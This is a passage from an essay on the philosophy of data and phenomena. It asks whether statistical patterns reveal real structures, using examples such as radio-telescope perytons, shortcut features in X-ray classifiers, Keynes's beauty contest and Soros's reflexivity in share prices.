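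The argument about economy is stronger, because it shows that the same test can give different results on different datasets. Within a given dataset, though, the test still excludes some patterns. The pattern 10, 0, 10, 0 makes the description of the four numbers in the table above longer, and most arbitrary patterns would do the same in a large dataset. Dennett's tests can show whether a pattern is present in certain data and whether it helps to predict more data of some kind, but they don't establish that it corresponds to a separate structure in the world.

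That gap matters more for the errors in this field than the exact boundary does. In the archive that records only people with trait A or trait B, the rule "no A, therefore B" shortens the description and predicts new records perfectly. It therefore passes both of Dennett's tests as a pattern in the archive, but it is false of the population.

### Are phenomena patterns at all?

McAllister's critics mostly attack his starting point. In *Data and phenomena*, the philosopher Bruce Glymour (2000) argues that McAllister, like Bogen and Woodward, is wrong to think he needs the distinction between data and phenomena. Statisticians already distinguish a sample from the population it comes from, and Glymour takes a phenomenon to be just a statistic of the population.

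This fits the archive, but it does not answer McAllister, because one can divide the figures for a whole population into pattern and remainder in just as many ways. It also leaves out causes. In Hardt and Recht's example, the link between body weight and heart disease is true of the population but is not causal.

Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion*, denies that phenomena have to be patterns in data, using the discovery of a planet around the star 51 Pegasi as his example. In 1995, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported that the star's speed towards and away from the Earth rose and fell in a regular cycle, so that their data points lay along a smooth wave. But astronomers wanted to know whether the star had a planet, and a pulsating star or dark spots rotating with its surface could have produced the same wave. Other methods could have found the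 same planet from quite different patterns in the data.

This answers McAllister's 1997 argument, which assumed that every phenomenon corresponds to a pattern in data. The 2026 argument rests only on the weaker claim that evidence about the world comes in the form of patterns, and the planet does not contradict that. Astronomers still had to check further data, such as whether the star's brightness changed, to rule out that the star was pulsating. McAllister can therefore accept the example and still hold that every pattern has some cause.

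Apel's example does show that a pattern can be real while its cause remains unsettled. Nobody could have learned from the wave alone whether it came from a planet or a pulsation. McAllister has what he calls a hunch that distinct patterns are evidence of distinct structures. Even if he is right, an astronomer could not use the hunch to identify the structure behind a given pattern.

Apel thinks that what counts as a phenomenon depends partly on scientists, who call something a phenomenon when they have good enough reasons to accept it and can use it as evidence or try to explain it. How much people know affects whether they call the planet a phenomenon, but not whether it exists.

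Woodward's own position is close to this. He wrote in 1989 that the pattern an investigator looks for should be "not just an artifact of the particular detection techniques we employ". *Data and phenomena* (Woodward 2011) restates the distinction and responds to several critics. McAllister replies to the stability requirement that a larger dataset, with results from many techniques, still contains infinitely many patterns. That is true, but it misses the purpose of a second technique. The two neutral-current experiments had different sources of error, so an effect that appeared in both was unlikely to come from a fault in either. The second experiment ruled out particular rival causes, which is a different task from sorting all possible patterns into two groups.

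A realist could also accept McAllister's claim that one dataset reveals many structures. Brading, in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, urges realists not to reject this kind of pluralism from the start. The sea-level example supports her advice, since the Earth's rotation, its uneven gravity and the wind are all real, and none is the single true cause of the sea's height.

### What a pattern is evidence of

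Some of the clearest mistakes involve patterns with a real cause. *What's the Signal?* describes "perytons", brief signals in a radio telescope's data. They resembled fast radio bursts, which come from far outside our galaxy, and their patterns were stronger and more stable than those of the real bursts. The perytons came from a microwave oven, and they stopped when the researchers banned its use during observations.

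The oven's signal would have done well on a test for strength or stability. The pattern was in the data, it recurred, and something in the world produced it. Only a claim that it came from space would have been wrong. Similarly, the metal tokens on the X-rays are good evidence of which hospital took a picture but poor evidence of what is in the patient's lungs.

The dispute over which patterns are real matters less to a hospital than one might expect. If McAllister is right, the token is as real as a shadow on the lung, but the classifier has still made a mistake. If Bogen and Woodward are right, the mistake is to confuse the disease with another cause that produces the same prediction. In both cases, finding the mistake means listing what else could have produced the pattern and looking for data that would distinguish between the possible causes. That takes knowledge of hospitals or ovens.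 McAllister excludes such knowledge from a test of what exists because he wants the test to work before anyone knows anything about the world, but someone checking a model always knows something about the world already.

### When beliefs help to make the facts

A share price depends on what investors think, whereas the height of the sea is the same whatever oceanographers think it is. This makes it harder to say what a pattern in prices should be evidence of.

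In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from 100 photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average choice of all the readers. To win, a reader should ignore her own taste and guess what the others will choose. But the others are guessing too, so she has to guess what most readers expect most readers to choose.

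Suppose readers come to believe that faces in the top row usually win, so they all choose from the top row, and those faces win. The pattern would pass Dennett's tests, because it allows a shorter description of past winners and predicts the next ones. But it is evidence about the readers, not the faces, and it will last only as long as readers believe it.

The same can happen with an asset that people intend to sell again. If investors want a return of $r$ a year, they will pay

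$$\text{price now} = \frac{\text{expected price next year} + \text{payment during the year}}{1 + r}.$$

If an asset pays $5 a year forever and the discount rate $r$ is 5%, the payments are worth 5/0.05, or $100. But if investors expect to sell the asset for $110.50 next year, they can sensibly pay (110.50 + 5)/1.05 = $110 today. The extra $10 depends entirely on what they expect other people to pay. For that extra to last, it has to grow by 5% a year, to $10.50, then about $11.03, and after 50 years to about $115, which is more than the payments are worth. A model trained on these prices would learn that the price rises steadily, and its predictions would be right until buyers stopped expecting the rise.

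In Keynes's competition, the readers' opinions decide who wins but do not change the faces being judged. The investor George Soros argued in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) that in markets, people's views can affect the situation they are trying to understand, and the changed situation then affects their views. He called this two-way connection *reflexivity*. One of his examples was the 1960s boom in conglomerates, companies that grew by buying other companies.

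Suppose a fashionable company earns $10 million a year on 10 million shares, or $1 a share. Investors pay 20 times earnings, or $20 a share. The company then buys an unfashionable one that also earns $10 million but costs only 10 times earnings, or $100 million, and pays with 5 million new shares. The combined company earns $20 million on 15 million shares, or $1.33 a share. Earnings per share have risen by a third although neither business has improved. If investors take this as a sign of good management and still pay 20 times earnings, the share price rises to $26.67, which makes the next purchase easier.

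Part of this gain remains even if investors become less optimistic. If they later pay only 10 times earnings, the shares will be worth $13.33, compared with $10 without the purchase. The original owners gained at the expense of the other company's owners, who accepted overpriced shares. A belief about the company therefore changed its earnings per share. Soros's idea is hard to test because it does not specify when such a loop will start or reverse, but the example shows that a company's share price can affect even its future payments.

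### Three meanings of market reality

A claim that a model has discovered something real about a market could be about the next price, the future payments from an asset, or what the price would be if nobody used the model. These can all differ. Suppose a share costs $100 and a widely used model forecasts a price of $112 next month. Its users buy, and the price reaches $110. Without the model, it would have reached $104. The company's future payments turn out to have been worth $95.

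| Claim | Correct figure | Error of the $112 forecast | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price next month | $110 | $2 | Wait a month |
| The value of the future payments | $95 | $17 | Wait for the payments, then choose an interest rate to compare them with money today |
| The price next month if nobody used the model | $104 | $8 | Vary the use of the model at random and compare averages |

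Only the first claim can be checked by looking it up. The second requires a judgement about how much less a later payment is worth, and by Soros's argument the payments may also depend on the price. The third is about something that did not happen, so no record of a single share can contain it.

The $110 price is real even though the model helped to cause it. A buyer has to pay it, and a trader who bought at $100 and sells in time makes a profit. The rise is also good evidence that people were using the model. But it is misleading to read it as news about the company, or as proof that the model used information not yet reflected in the price.

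This also explains why people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether an influential model is accurate. The Zestimate's error rate and the option formula's close fit to prices in the late 1970s concern the first kind of claim but don't settle the third.

Making money cannot settle a disagreement about which patterns in share prices are real, because a large bet on a share can move the price and create part of its own profit. In Dennett's example of two bettors, the bets have no effect on the series.

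The price without the model is not always the right standard either. A $20 note would be worth no more than its paper if nobody expected others to accept it, but a shopkeeper who takes one for $20 of groceries has not made a mistake. Her claim is that the next person will accept the note, and people's shared belief makes that true.
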